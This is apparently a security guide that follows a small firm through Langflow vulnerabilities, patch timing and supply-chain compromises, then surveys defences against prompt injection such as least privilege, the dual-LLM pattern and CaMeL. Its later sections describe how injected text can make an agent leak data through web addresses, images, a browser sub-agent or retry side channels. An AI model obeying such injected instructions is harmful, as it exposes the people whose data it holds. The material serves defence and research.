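Langflow's release notes wrongly said that version 1.8.2 fixed CVE-2026-33017, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database treated that version as safe. The maintainers' advisory gave 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but it was not yet available. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in the code of 1.8.2. They then ran the public demonstration of the attack, which worked on both the ordinary package and the official Docker image. The maintainers quickly corrected the record, but by then users had requested and received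 a Docker image of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade.

Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, 27 days after the advisory and five days after the federal deadline. Until then, the only fixed version was a nightly build, an automatic release of unfinished work used for testing. Engelberg and Ouzan checked that the demonstration attack failed on the nightly build and recommended switching to it. Before 1.9.0 was available, Techzine advised its readers to install it, though it also suggested blocking the vulnerable address.

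The text of NVD's record covers all Langflow versions before 1.9.0, but the machine-readable list in its change history stops at 1.8.2. Langflow also released 1.8.4 before 1.9.0, and the changes in NewReleases' *github langflow-ai/langflow 1.8.4* include no security fix. A scanning tool that relies on such a list might fail to flag a server running 1.8.4.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0, so the newspapers that disagreed about the score were using different versions of the scale. Both scores count as critical, and an operator should respond the same way to either.

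### One repair led to the next flaw

Langflow had already had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, which became public in April 2025. Strangers could send code to a server address that was supposed to check it, and the server ran the code. The maintainers fixed this by requiring a login at that address. Help Net Security reports that Aviral Srivastava found the March flaw by studying this fix. Another address had the same kind of weakness, but requiring a login there would not work because public workflows have to run without one. The advisory instead recommended that the server stop accepting workflows from visitors.

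Attackers can also study patches to find flaws, although Help Net Security thinks it less likely that they found the flaw this way. When a supplier closes one entry point to a dangerous function, operators should expect someone to look for others. They should therefore keep any general protection, such as a login in front of the whole server, after the upgrade.

Meanwhile, attackers kept using the older flaw. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks mentions of the flaw, includes social media posts from November 2026 about an attack on a decoy run by VulnCheck. According to the posts, the attacker wanted keys for AI services and used an address connected to a campaign of AI agents that Microsoft had described. Social media posts are weak evidence, and an attack on a decoy does not show that any real server was still vulnerable. But the posts suggest that someone was still trying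 the flaw about nineteen months after version 1.3.0 fixed it.

By 30 October 2026, the KEV catalog held six Langflow flaws, including these five.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Added to KEV | Federal deadline | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without logging in | 5 May 2025 | 26 May 2025 | 21 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 14 |
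| CVE-2025-34291 | Run code and take over the system | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 14 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's workflow after logging in | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 3 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code on a default installation without logging in | 5 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 2 |

The date for the last entry comes from The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026). CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) puts the listing a day earlier, which would have given agencies three days to comply. The deadlines became much shorter after CISA issued Directive 26-04 in June, but they still run from the listing, which comes after the first attacks. Sysdig first saw CVE-2026-55255 used on 25 June, so an agency that took until the July deadline to comply would have been open to attack for fifteen days.

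Attackers also use Langflow flaws that are missing from CISA's catalog. CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses try to exploit CVE-2026-33497 in the second half of August, and CISA had not listed it by the end of October. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September, and *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported attempts on a critical Langflow flaw in October.

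Version 1.10.1 would fix the three flaws that Pellwick found by matching its inventory, but it would leave two others unfixed. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes these two flaws, which are both rated 9.8 and affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, offers no workaround, and only version 1.13.0 fixes these two flaws. Langflow released 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, 22 October, so a cautious administrator who chose the smaller upgrade that day would still have had both flaws.

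### How quickly attacks usually begin

Sysdig compares its twenty hours with figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that covers more than 83,000 CVEs. The project found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. In its 2023 data, attackers had a way to use 44% of exploited flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days. The company, which sells software that detects intrusions as they happen, recommends such detection as the main defence when patching is too slow.

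The trend is probably real, but it looks steeper than it is because a flaw enters the data only after somebody has exploited it. A flaw from December 2024 that attackers exploited overnight appeared at once, but one that takes them 771 days to exploit will not appear until early 2027. The median for recent years will therefore rise as slower attacks are added, though it would take a great many of them to bring it back to the 2018 figure.

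The figures also leave out flaws that nobody exploits. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of published flaws (an invented share), and 44% of those are first attacked within a day of publication. The chance that a new flaw is attacked within a day is then 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.9%. In this example, an operator who treated every new CVE as an emergency would be wasting effort more than 99 times in 100. Langflow is an unusually bad case because attackers already know the product, can often exploit its flaws without logging in, and can find valuable keys on its servers. Sysdig set up its decoys for a flaw that looked attractive, so its result is a fair guide to similar flaws but not to the average one.

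The amount of warning defenders appear to get also depends on which publication date is used. In VulnCheck's count, nearly a quarter of exploited flaws were under attack by the day their CVE was published. The March flaw would probably fall in that group, because attacks began on 18 March and its CVE record reached NVD on the 20th. Yet the advisory on GitHub had given defenders twenty hours of warning. Some attacks that seem to come before any warning may therefore have followed an earlier advisory that the researchers did not count.

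Attackers were slow to exploit CVE-2026-33497, which lets a stranger read files on a Langflow server. A fix was available before the March advisory. On 13 July 2026, somebody added a test for the flaw to Nuclei, a free scanning tool that both defenders and attackers use. CrowdSec began watching for attacks on 3 August and saw the first on the 19th. An operator could have taken weeks to patch this flaw without harm, but could not have known that beforehand.

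### What to do on the first day

The first steps should be quick and easy to undo, because the advisory may turn out not to apply. The company should also decide in advance who may disconnect which systems, including at weekends. If only the owner of Pellwick can approve disconnecting a server, and she is on a flight, the company will lose the working day between the advisory and the first attack.

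1. Confirm the exposure. Look up the version on the running server, because the inventory may be wrong, and try to reach the server from a connection outside the company. For the March flaw, also check whether automatic login is on and whether anyone has published a workflow. If nobody can find out within an hour, assume that the server is exposed.
2. Remove public access. Disconnecting the server from the internet is the safest choice. If people outside need it, put a gateway with its own login in front of it, or at least block the vulnerable address there. Leave the machine switched on, since turning it off can destroy evidence of a break-in.
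3. Restrict outbound traffic. List the few outside services that the server needs, such as a model supplier, and block everything else. Every attacker Sysdig observed ran a command and then sent the result to a server of their own, which a list like this would have prevented.
4. Save, then patch. Copy the logs and the disk first, because an upgrade may overwrite traces of an intruder. Back up the database, the secret key and any uploaded files, then install the version that the maintainers' own advisory gives as fixed.
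5. Verify the repair. Check the version on every running copy, and compare the supplier's advisory with at least one independent source. A team with the skill can run the public demonstration against an isolated copy of the server, as Engelberg and Ouzan did, but never against the live system.
6. Rotate the keys that the server could reach. This means issuing new ones, putting them in place and cancelling the old ones. Do it after closing the hole, or the attacker may steal the new keys as well.
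7. Look for earlier entry. Search from before the advisory until the moment when access was cut off, starting with outbound connections to unfamiliar addresses. An investigation after a confirmed break-in is a larger job.

The upgrade can lock people out. Version 1.13 turns automatic login off by default, so a server that has relied on it needs an account with a working password before the upgrade. The Hacker News warns against deleting and reinstalling Langflow to get back in, because that can permanently remove the workflows. Since tired people make this kind of mistake and public access has already been removed, Pellwick can leave the upgrade until the next morning.

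Operators are tempted to skip the last two steps once the software is up to date. In the MeriTalk article on October's PHP flaws, Travis Rosiek of the security firm Rubrik points out that closing a vulnerability does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Replacing keys matters too. One of the files exposed by CVE-2026-33497 holds the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who has copied this key can still forge a login after the upgrade, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key after upgrading.

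Pellwick's server has been open to the internet for months, so Pellwick should assume that the two keys on it have leaked. They give access to the order database and the account with the model supplier. Replacing them takes perhaps an hour, much less work than proving that nobody copied them.

### What each stopgap leaves open

For 27 days in March and April, operators who did not want a nightly build had only stopgaps. Each one stops some attacks but may lead people to think it stops them all.

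| Stopgap | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the server from the internet | Direct attacks by strangers | Attacks from other machines on the company's network |
| Adding a gateway with its own login | The same attacks, while staff can still work from home | Stolen passwords, flaws in the gateway, and any route around it |
| Blocking the vulnerable address | Use of this flaw from outside the gateway | Every other flaw in the product |
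| Turning off automatic login and unpublishing all workflows | The conditions that the March flaw needs | Flaws that do not need those conditions |
| Restricting outbound traffic | Downloads of further malicious programs, and theft of data through unapproved addresses | Damage to the server, and theft through services on the approved list |
| Installing a nightly build | The flaw itself | New faults in unfinished software |

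Blocking one address is the narrowest stopgap in the table, though it appeals to busy people because it disrupts only public workflows. Blocking the address used in the 2025 flaw would not have protected an operator from the March flaw, which used a different address. The block is reasonable for a few hours while someone arranges a login, but not for a month.

A setting can be very effective when it removes something the attack requires. According to the advisory, an attacker needs a public workflow and its identifier to use the March flaw, and with automatic login on, a stranger can create such a workflow. Strict settings kept out the AI agent that Unit 42 followed, but they protect a server from one flaw and don't make its owner less of a target.

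Even a disconnected server is still somewhat exposed. The Hacker News (2026) describes CVE-2025-34291, from the table of KEV entries, as an origin validation error. A program with this type of flaw fails to check which website a request comes from, so a hostile page may be able to attack it through an employee's browser, as with Ray. The gateway does not help if the employee has already logged in to it.

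Stopgaps also tend to stay in place after the emergency. Then someone reopens the server for a demonstration, or an engineer deletes a strange rule without knowing why it is there. Pellwick should record an owner and an end date for each stopgap in the same list as the flaw, and mark the flaw as fixed only after verifying the upgrade.

### When the update is the attack

On 19 March 2026, two days after the Langflow advisory, attackers compromised Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for finding known flaws in software. Help Net Security attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and malicious Docker images. They also tampered with two components that programmers use to run Trivy automatically when they build software.

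Pinning a version, which many programmers do to avoid unwanted updates, often would not have helped in this case. The attackers moved the version labels of those two components so that old, trusted labels pointed to malicious code. In at least one of the components, that code stole passwords and keys. Anyone whose build system then fetched a component by its label received the malicious copy, even if they had not chosen to update.

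The Trivy compromise probably led to the compromise of LiteLLM, the model gateway. Attackers published malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI, the public index most Python programmers use to install software. BerriAI, which makes LiteLLM, stopped releasing new versions and brought in the security firm Mandiant to review how it builds and distributes them. Help Net Security cites an estimate by the security firm Wiz that 36% of the cloud environments it monitors contain LiteLLM. Fewer may have been affected, since an environment with an older, clean copy was safe from the malicious packages until somebody updated it.

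The timing of these attacks makes it hard to set a simple rule. In the same week, the safest course was to act on Langflow within hours and to leave Trivy alone. A hurried operator might even have downloaded a fresh copy of Trivy to check whether the company had a vulnerable Langflow server.

Some precautions reduce this risk without adding much delay. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. If a component is pinned by its hash instead of its label, the build fails when someone swaps the contents. However, a matching hash only shows that the file is the one somebody chose earlier. Pinning would not have protected a programmer who selected the malicious Trivy release and recorded its hash.

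The third step of the first-day procedure limits what an update can reach, so it protects Pellwick from a malicious update as well as from an attacker who uses the flaw. A scanner that runs with no passwords has little to steal, and outbound restrictions make it harder to send anything out.

### How long to wait before updating

Waiting a few days before installing an update gives other people time to discover that it is malicious or broken. By 27 March, eight days after the Trivy compromise, Aqua Security and BerriAI had published instructions for affected users. Someone who delayed every update by eight days would have heard about the compromise before installing an affected release, provided that their components did not update themselves. But delay relies on other people installing the update first, and it leaves a known flaw unpatched for the same eight days.

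A rough calculation can show which risk is larger. Let h be the chance per day that someone attacks the unpatched system successfully, and L the damage that this would do. Let m be the chance that a new release is malicious, f the share of malicious releases that somebody exposes within d days, and M the damage from installing one. Waiting d days is worthwhile if

m × f × M > (1 − (1 − h)ᵈ) × L

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected loss that it allows.

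Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious, that others would expose 90% of malicious releases within a week, and that a break-in through either a malicious release or the unpatched weakness would do £60,000 of damage. Waiting a week to patch then avoids an expected loss of £5.40. If the server is on the internet and has a 5% chance per day of a successful attack, the same wait adds an expected loss of about £18,100. These figures are all invented, and nobody can measure the share of malicious releases well. But even if malicious releases were a hundred times more common, Pellwick should still patch at once.

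With the same figures, waiting a week is better when h is below about 1 in 78,000 per day. That is true of a routine release with no security fix, because there is no known flaw to attack in the meantime, and of a flaw in a program that never handles anything from outside. In these cases, a week's delay does little harm and protects against both malicious releases and broken ones, which are far more common.

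A stopgap lowers h, which can make it safe to wait when it was not before. Once Pellwick has disconnected the Langflow server, it may have a day or two to read what other users say about the new version and to try it on a copy. Disconnecting comes first because it is the only step with no risk of installing something worse. But h does not fall to zero, so the operator has to avoid treating the problem as solved once the server is disconnected.

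The calculation treats the daily risk as constant, although it can jump when someone publishes an exploit. M may also be much larger than L for a tool such as Trivy, which can run inside the build system with access to many passwords, or for a gateway such as LiteLLM. The calculation also omits the orders and staff time lost when an upgrade fails. None of this is likely to reverse the result for an exposed server with a flaw under attack, but it could easily do so in closer cases.

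Pellwick can turn this into a one-page rule. If a flaw lets strangers take control of a system they can reach, the person on duty removes public access within an hour of reading the advisory, without waiting for a KEV listing. The company then installs a fixed version within a day, or keeps the system disconnected until one exists. All other updates wait a week, unless a new advisory moves them into the first group. Tools that run during software builds never update themselves, and the company pins them by hash.

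Under this rule, Pellwick would at first have treated Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October, as a routine update and planned to install it on the 29th. On the 28th, IBM published its bulletin about the two critical flaws. If the server was still on the internet, Pellwick would have had to take it off within the hour and upgrade it within a day. If the server had been behind a gateway since the spring, strangers could not have reached it directly, and Pellwick could have installed 1.13.0 on the 29th as planned.

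## Limiting the damage when no full fix exists

Pellwick's register will still list prompt injection as an open weakness in the email assistant after the Langflow upgrade. No release will fix that weakness, so the engineers should assume that the assistant will sometimes obey an attacker, and they should work out what it could do then. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases a design rule on this assumption. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

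Restricting what a system's tools can access holds up well against an attacker who keeps trying. A better model may only force a fraudster to send more emails, but if the order lookup tool cannot open other people's orders, he cannot get their addresses through it however many emails he sends.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. For an agent, this means limiting what each tool can access as well as which tools it has. Pellwick's assistant has to look up orders, but it needs only those of the customer who wrote, and probably only the delivery status and date.

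Permissions that each look harmless can allow harm when combined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file-tidying assistant that can only search for and move files. An injected instruction could make it search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with all of them together.

The lookup tool, as Pellwick first built it, shows how a program becomes a confused deputy. The tool logs in to the order database with a password that opens every order. When a stranger's email mentions someone else's order number, the model requests that order, and the database returns the record because the password is valid. Every component has worked as intended, yet the stranger has used the assistant's authority to read something he had no right to see. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026)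 warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

The classical fix is to attach the authority to the request. Some operating systems do this with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and grant the right to use it. Pellwick can get much the same effect with ordinary code. Before the model runs, the application identifies the sender and gives the lookup tool access to only that customer's orders. An attacker can still confuse the model, but can't use it to reach other customers' orders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises that a model that processes email from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools.

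### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data to them. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

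An agent can send data to an attacker without an email tool, so the route out is easy to overlook. If the agent can open web pages, an injected instruction can make it request a page from the attacker's site with a customer's postcode in the URL. The attacker then reads the postcode in the site's server logs. An image in a chat reply can leak data the same way when the user's browser loads it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a rule for developers. Until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it "can process untrustworthy inputs", "can have access to sensitive systems or private data", and "can change state or communicate externally". If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not run autonomously.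 At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent that a spammer wants to use to steal an inbox's contents. The developer could remove A by letting the agent read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it where it has no sensitive data. The developer could also remove C by letting the agent send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening internal files.

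The rule is easy to remember, and a developer can check a design against it in a few minutes. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. If Pellwick had an agent that read product reviews and updated the shop's pages, a hostile review could make it publish insults or scam links. In its text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

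The rule also treats each property as either present or absent, although most useful work falls between the two. An assistant that can see one customer's delivery date and one that can open every order both have access to private data, but the second is far more dangerous. "Trusted sender" is also a loose category, because a friend may forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. A fresh session helps only if nothing hostile carries over into it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* warns that an agent can store an injected instruction in memory and act on it much later.

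### Designs that keep hostile text away from decisions

An operator can also restrict what untrusted text can influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this, all of which reduce the agent's ability to handle arbitrary tasks.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. If a customer writes that she has forgotten her password, the model selects "send the link to the settings page", and ordinary code sends it. The result never returns to the model, so nothing in it can inject instructions. If the request itself is hostile, the worst outcome is that the model picks the wrong action from a list of safe ones. But programmers have to foresee every kind of request, and the assistant cannot combine results or notice that an answer makes no sense.

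A less restrictive defense is to have the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Using only her request, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. The software runs those steps and refuses any others, so a hostile calendar entry cannot add a second recipient or delete a file. It can still rewrite the body of the email, because the plan fixes the actions but not their contents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore counts an injection as successful if it corrupts a value that the plan uses, even when the agent makes only the planned calls.

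This pattern works only if the person making the request is trustworthy. The manager has no reason to attack her own calendar, but Pellwick's assistant takes requests from strangers. If a model planned its actions from a customer's email, an attacker posing as a customer could dictate the plan.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates reading from acting:

1. A privileged model receives the trusted request. It can use tools but never sees untrusted text.
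2. When the task involves such text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model extracts, say, an email address, and ordinary software stores this under a label such as VAR1.
4. The privileged model asks for an email to VAR1 without learning what VAR1 contains.
5. The software substitutes the real address when it sends the email.

An attacker can still take over the quarantined model and make it return a false address, but limiting what that model may return reduces the danger. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file treated as an invoice, but that file cannot affect how the system handles the others. If a model must choose from k possible answers, each answer carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for yes or no and two bits for four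 categories. A paragraph of free text has room for a whole address or another injected instruction.

Context minimisation removes text once it has served its purpose. If a customer asks for a quote on a car and includes an instruction to offer a large discount, the system can first turn the message into a database query and then delete the message. The model that writes the reply receives only the query and its result.

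### How CaMeL tracks data

A dual LLM system can choose the right action and still perform it with a value that an attacker supplied. For example, if an employee asks an agent to send Tuesday's meeting notes to a client whose address is in the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes could replace that address with their own. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to catch such cases by recording where every value came from.

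The planning model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the notes, has a quarantined model find the address, and sends the email. A separate interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. An attacker who tampered with the notes could not add a step to the program, but could replace the client's address with their own.

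The labels are meant to prevent that. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up that adds checks before a program runs, explains that they record a value's sources and its permitted readers. When a program combines values x and y into a new value z, the labels have to combine too:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Everything that contributed to z counts as one of its sources, and only someone allowed to read both x and y may read z. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy written as ordinary code. A policy for email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the message. The attacker is not allowed to read the notes, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to decide.

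CaMeL therefore offers two protections that do not depend on a model recognising an attack. Untrusted text cannot add actions to the program, although it may affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the policies and labels are right, the program also cannot openly send private data to anyone who should not have it.

This guarantee does not cover several harms. Narisetty and colleagues include misleading text among them. A hostile document can make CaMeL produce a false summary, because a summary is only text. Labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance when an employee pastes a stranger's message into her own request and the system treats all of it as trusted. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted content, such as paying a bill using instructions in a file. Tracking can show that the account number came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine.

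### What CaMeL costs, and what later work found

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 everyday office, banking and travel tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark without a successful injection of the kind it is designed to stop. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, a rough measure of the extra cost of running the models.

The loss of completed tasks can be much greater. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with two newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its data policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with each model. Because there were only 16 tasks, the margin of error on the 37.5% figure is about 27 percentage points, but another group found a similar fall on a different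 part of the benchmark. An operator who reads that a product "uses CaMeL" should ask whether its policies were on when its performance was measured.

The policies had few attacks left to stop in these tests. Of the completed attack runs, 5 of 622 succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Garby and colleagues explain that about two thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the task's program would never contain, so planning before reading had already blocked them. The attacks also came from a fixed list. An attacker who knew what a particular program would do would target the values it used, where the policies matter most.

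Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, with mathematically proven tracking. With enforcement on, it completed 65% to 75% of the same banking runs. Its planner can approve the use of particular untrusted data before the agent reads any. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on a task that told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced.

The same researchers found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a variable starts as "yes", and a program changes it to "no" only if a customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so it is still labeled as readable by anyone, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. Another leak occurs because CaMeL tries again after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and the tracking does not cover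 the loop that restarts the program. Twenty repetitions could reveal any whole number up to about a million. An attacker would still need a program that behaves this way, and the planner does not take requests from strangers, so these leaks are more gaps in the guarantee than ready-made attacks.

Defences that protect a single agent can also fail when agents give work to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran the CaMeL defence. The first asked the second for data on job applicants, summarised it, and told the third to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The first agent had treated it as data, but the third received it as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fix this by passing instructions and data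 between agents through separate channels. A company that connects two products that are each well defended should check how requests travel between them.

These researchers tested each agent running CaMeL alone, with its data policies off. Task success on an industrial benchmark fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Some of the loss occurs because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. On another benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% on undefended systems to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attempts without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger attacks might well succeed against the model.

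*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where it uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Some attacks that alter what the screen shows, including a fake cookie notice, still got past the design's extra checks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that someone has to write policies for each task, which also takes staff time.

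Operators who cannot rebuild an agent can restrict its tool calls with rules. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted calls and values, works without changes to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm that builds similar products, tested it on a small open model. Attacks achieved 25.8% of their goals without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to fool Progent achieved 2.6%. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. The results are limited evidence of what a skilled attacker could do, because the model was weak and only one handwritten attack targeted Progent.

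### Sandboxes and lists of permitted destinations

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It is valuable for any agent that runs code, because an injected instruction can then damage only what is inside the sandbox. An outbound allow-list specifies the addresses the program may contact and blocks the rest.

Willison reports that PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, using a web page with hidden text in tiny letters. The text could make the model collect passwords and code from the user's files, then send them out through a second agent that controlled a web browser. Even if limits on the first agent's own connections had worked as intended, they would not have stopped the browser from sending the data. An operator therefore has to apply the same limits to every tool and sub-agent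 that can reach the outside, including any that run on a supplier's servers.

An allow-list also fails when a permitted service accepts data from anyone with an account, as the theft of files through Claude Cowork showed. File-sharing sites, code repositories and online forms all do this. For each permitted address, the operator should check whether a stranger could open an account there and read what the agent sends. If so, the operator can route the agent's traffic through a gateway that adds the operator's own access key and rejects requests carrying any other key. This works only when the service identifies accounts in a way the gateway can check.

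A sandbox does not control what the agent reveals in its legitimate output. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that writes code to analyse a company database. Running the code in a sandbox protects the server, but the chart or table it produces may still contain salaries that the person asking has no right to see. Preventing that requires limits on the data.

### Asking a person first

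Most agent products can ask a person for approval before sending a message or deleting a file. If the person pays attention, this stops many attacks. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader may miss stolen data encoded in invisible characters. Exempting "safe" actions from approval creates other gaps. An assistant that can message colleagues without approval can't email data to an outsider directly, but it can ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

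The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop advanced models, fears that requests which users click through create only an illusion of oversight. It gives no figures for how often this happens. The arithmetic of the job at least makes the problem plausible. Suppose that someone at Pellwick approves 200 replies a day and that one in 10,000 contains an attack. She will see an attack about once every fifty working days, after thousands of harmless messages. If she reads one reply in five properly and recognises 90% of attacks when she does, she will stop 18% of them. (These figures are invented.)

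Approval works better when requests are rare and the screen shows the facts that matter. Ordinary code should display the real recipient and the source of any private data, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description of its next action. If Pellwick asked for approval of only ten unusual replies a day, the reviewer could read them all. The other 190 would then need technical limits that kept them harmless without her review.

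### OpenAI's comparison with a customer service desk

OpenAI combines these methods. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through lies and pressure. Its example is an email that reads like a routine office message about a restructuring and claims that the recipient's AI assistant has authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked 50% of the time.

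OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive its staff, so other systems limit how much each worker can give away. OpenAI recommends applying the same controls to an agent as to a human employee in that position. If Pellwick let its assistant refund up to £10 per order and £200 a day in total, attackers who deceived the assistant could not cost Pellwick more than £200 a day in refunds.

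OpenAI also looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. ChatGPT has a measure called Safe Url that is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

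This suits a general assistant, because its supplier cannot predict what millions of people will ask it to do. It leaves the assistant far more useful than a fixed list of actions would, but gives a weaker assurance than CaMeL because it depends on detecting the transfer and often on the user's judgement. OpenAI's account includes no miss rate for Safe Url. The comparison with human employees is also imperfect, because an attacker may be able to rent the same model and practise until a message works, which a fraudster cannot do with a copy of an employee. A company whose assistant does only a few jobs can use stricter controls than ChatGPT's.

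### Pellwick's email assistant, redesigned

Pellwick's assistant was built like a small general agent, with all three of Meta's properties. Pellwick cannot remove untrusted text, because the assistant's job is to answer strangers. But it can split the work so that no single model combines a stranger's text with broad access to data and the ability to send messages. The new version handles a message in five steps.

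1. The mail server checks that the message really came from the domain it claims, and the application looks for a customer account with that address. If either check fails, the message goes to staff.
2. A model without tools reads the message and returns one of four labels: delivery, returns, guarantee or other. The application treats any unexpected output as "other".
3. For a delivery question, ordinary code fetches the status and expected date of the sender's own orders. For returns and guarantees, it selects the standard information.
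4. The code puts these facts into a reply that staff wrote in advance, and sends it to the address on the customer's account.
5. For "other", a second model without tools drafts a reply from the message and the sender's order details. A member of staff checks the facts, edits the draft and sends it.

Pellwick does not need CaMeL for this because its programmers have already written the few plans the assistant can follow, and an email cannot add new ones.

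| Permission | Before | After | What the attacker loses | What Pellwick loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The whole mailbox | The current message only | Other customers' messages | Replies that take earlier correspondence into account |
| Opening orders | Any order, with all its details | The sender's own orders | Other customers' names, addresses and purchases | Automatic answers for people writing from a second address or about a gift |
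| Writing replies | Any text | Prepared replies, or drafts for staff | False promises and hostile links sent automatically | Instant answers to unusual questions |
| Sending mail | Any address | The address on the customer's account | A direct way to receive stolen data, or to send scams in Pellwick's name | Automatic messages to couriers and other third parties |
| Opening web pages | Any page | None | Theft through web addresses, and instructions hidden on pages | Live checks of a courier's tracking page |

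A fraudster who takes over the labelling model can only choose among four labels. The most he can do automatically is make the system send a customer a true but irrelevant message about her own order. Forging her address does not help him, because the reply goes to her.

The staff drafts carry most of the remaining risk. A hostile message could make the second model write that a manager has already approved a free replacement, and a busy employee might send the draft without checking. Pellwick can clearly mark drafts as unverified and display them as plain text, with links disabled and hidden characters removed. Employees should also check any promise of money or goods against the order system. Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox can still learn about her delivery. A mistake in the code that matches senders to accounts could expose orders again, but that would be an ordinary software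 flaw that the engineers can test for and correct.

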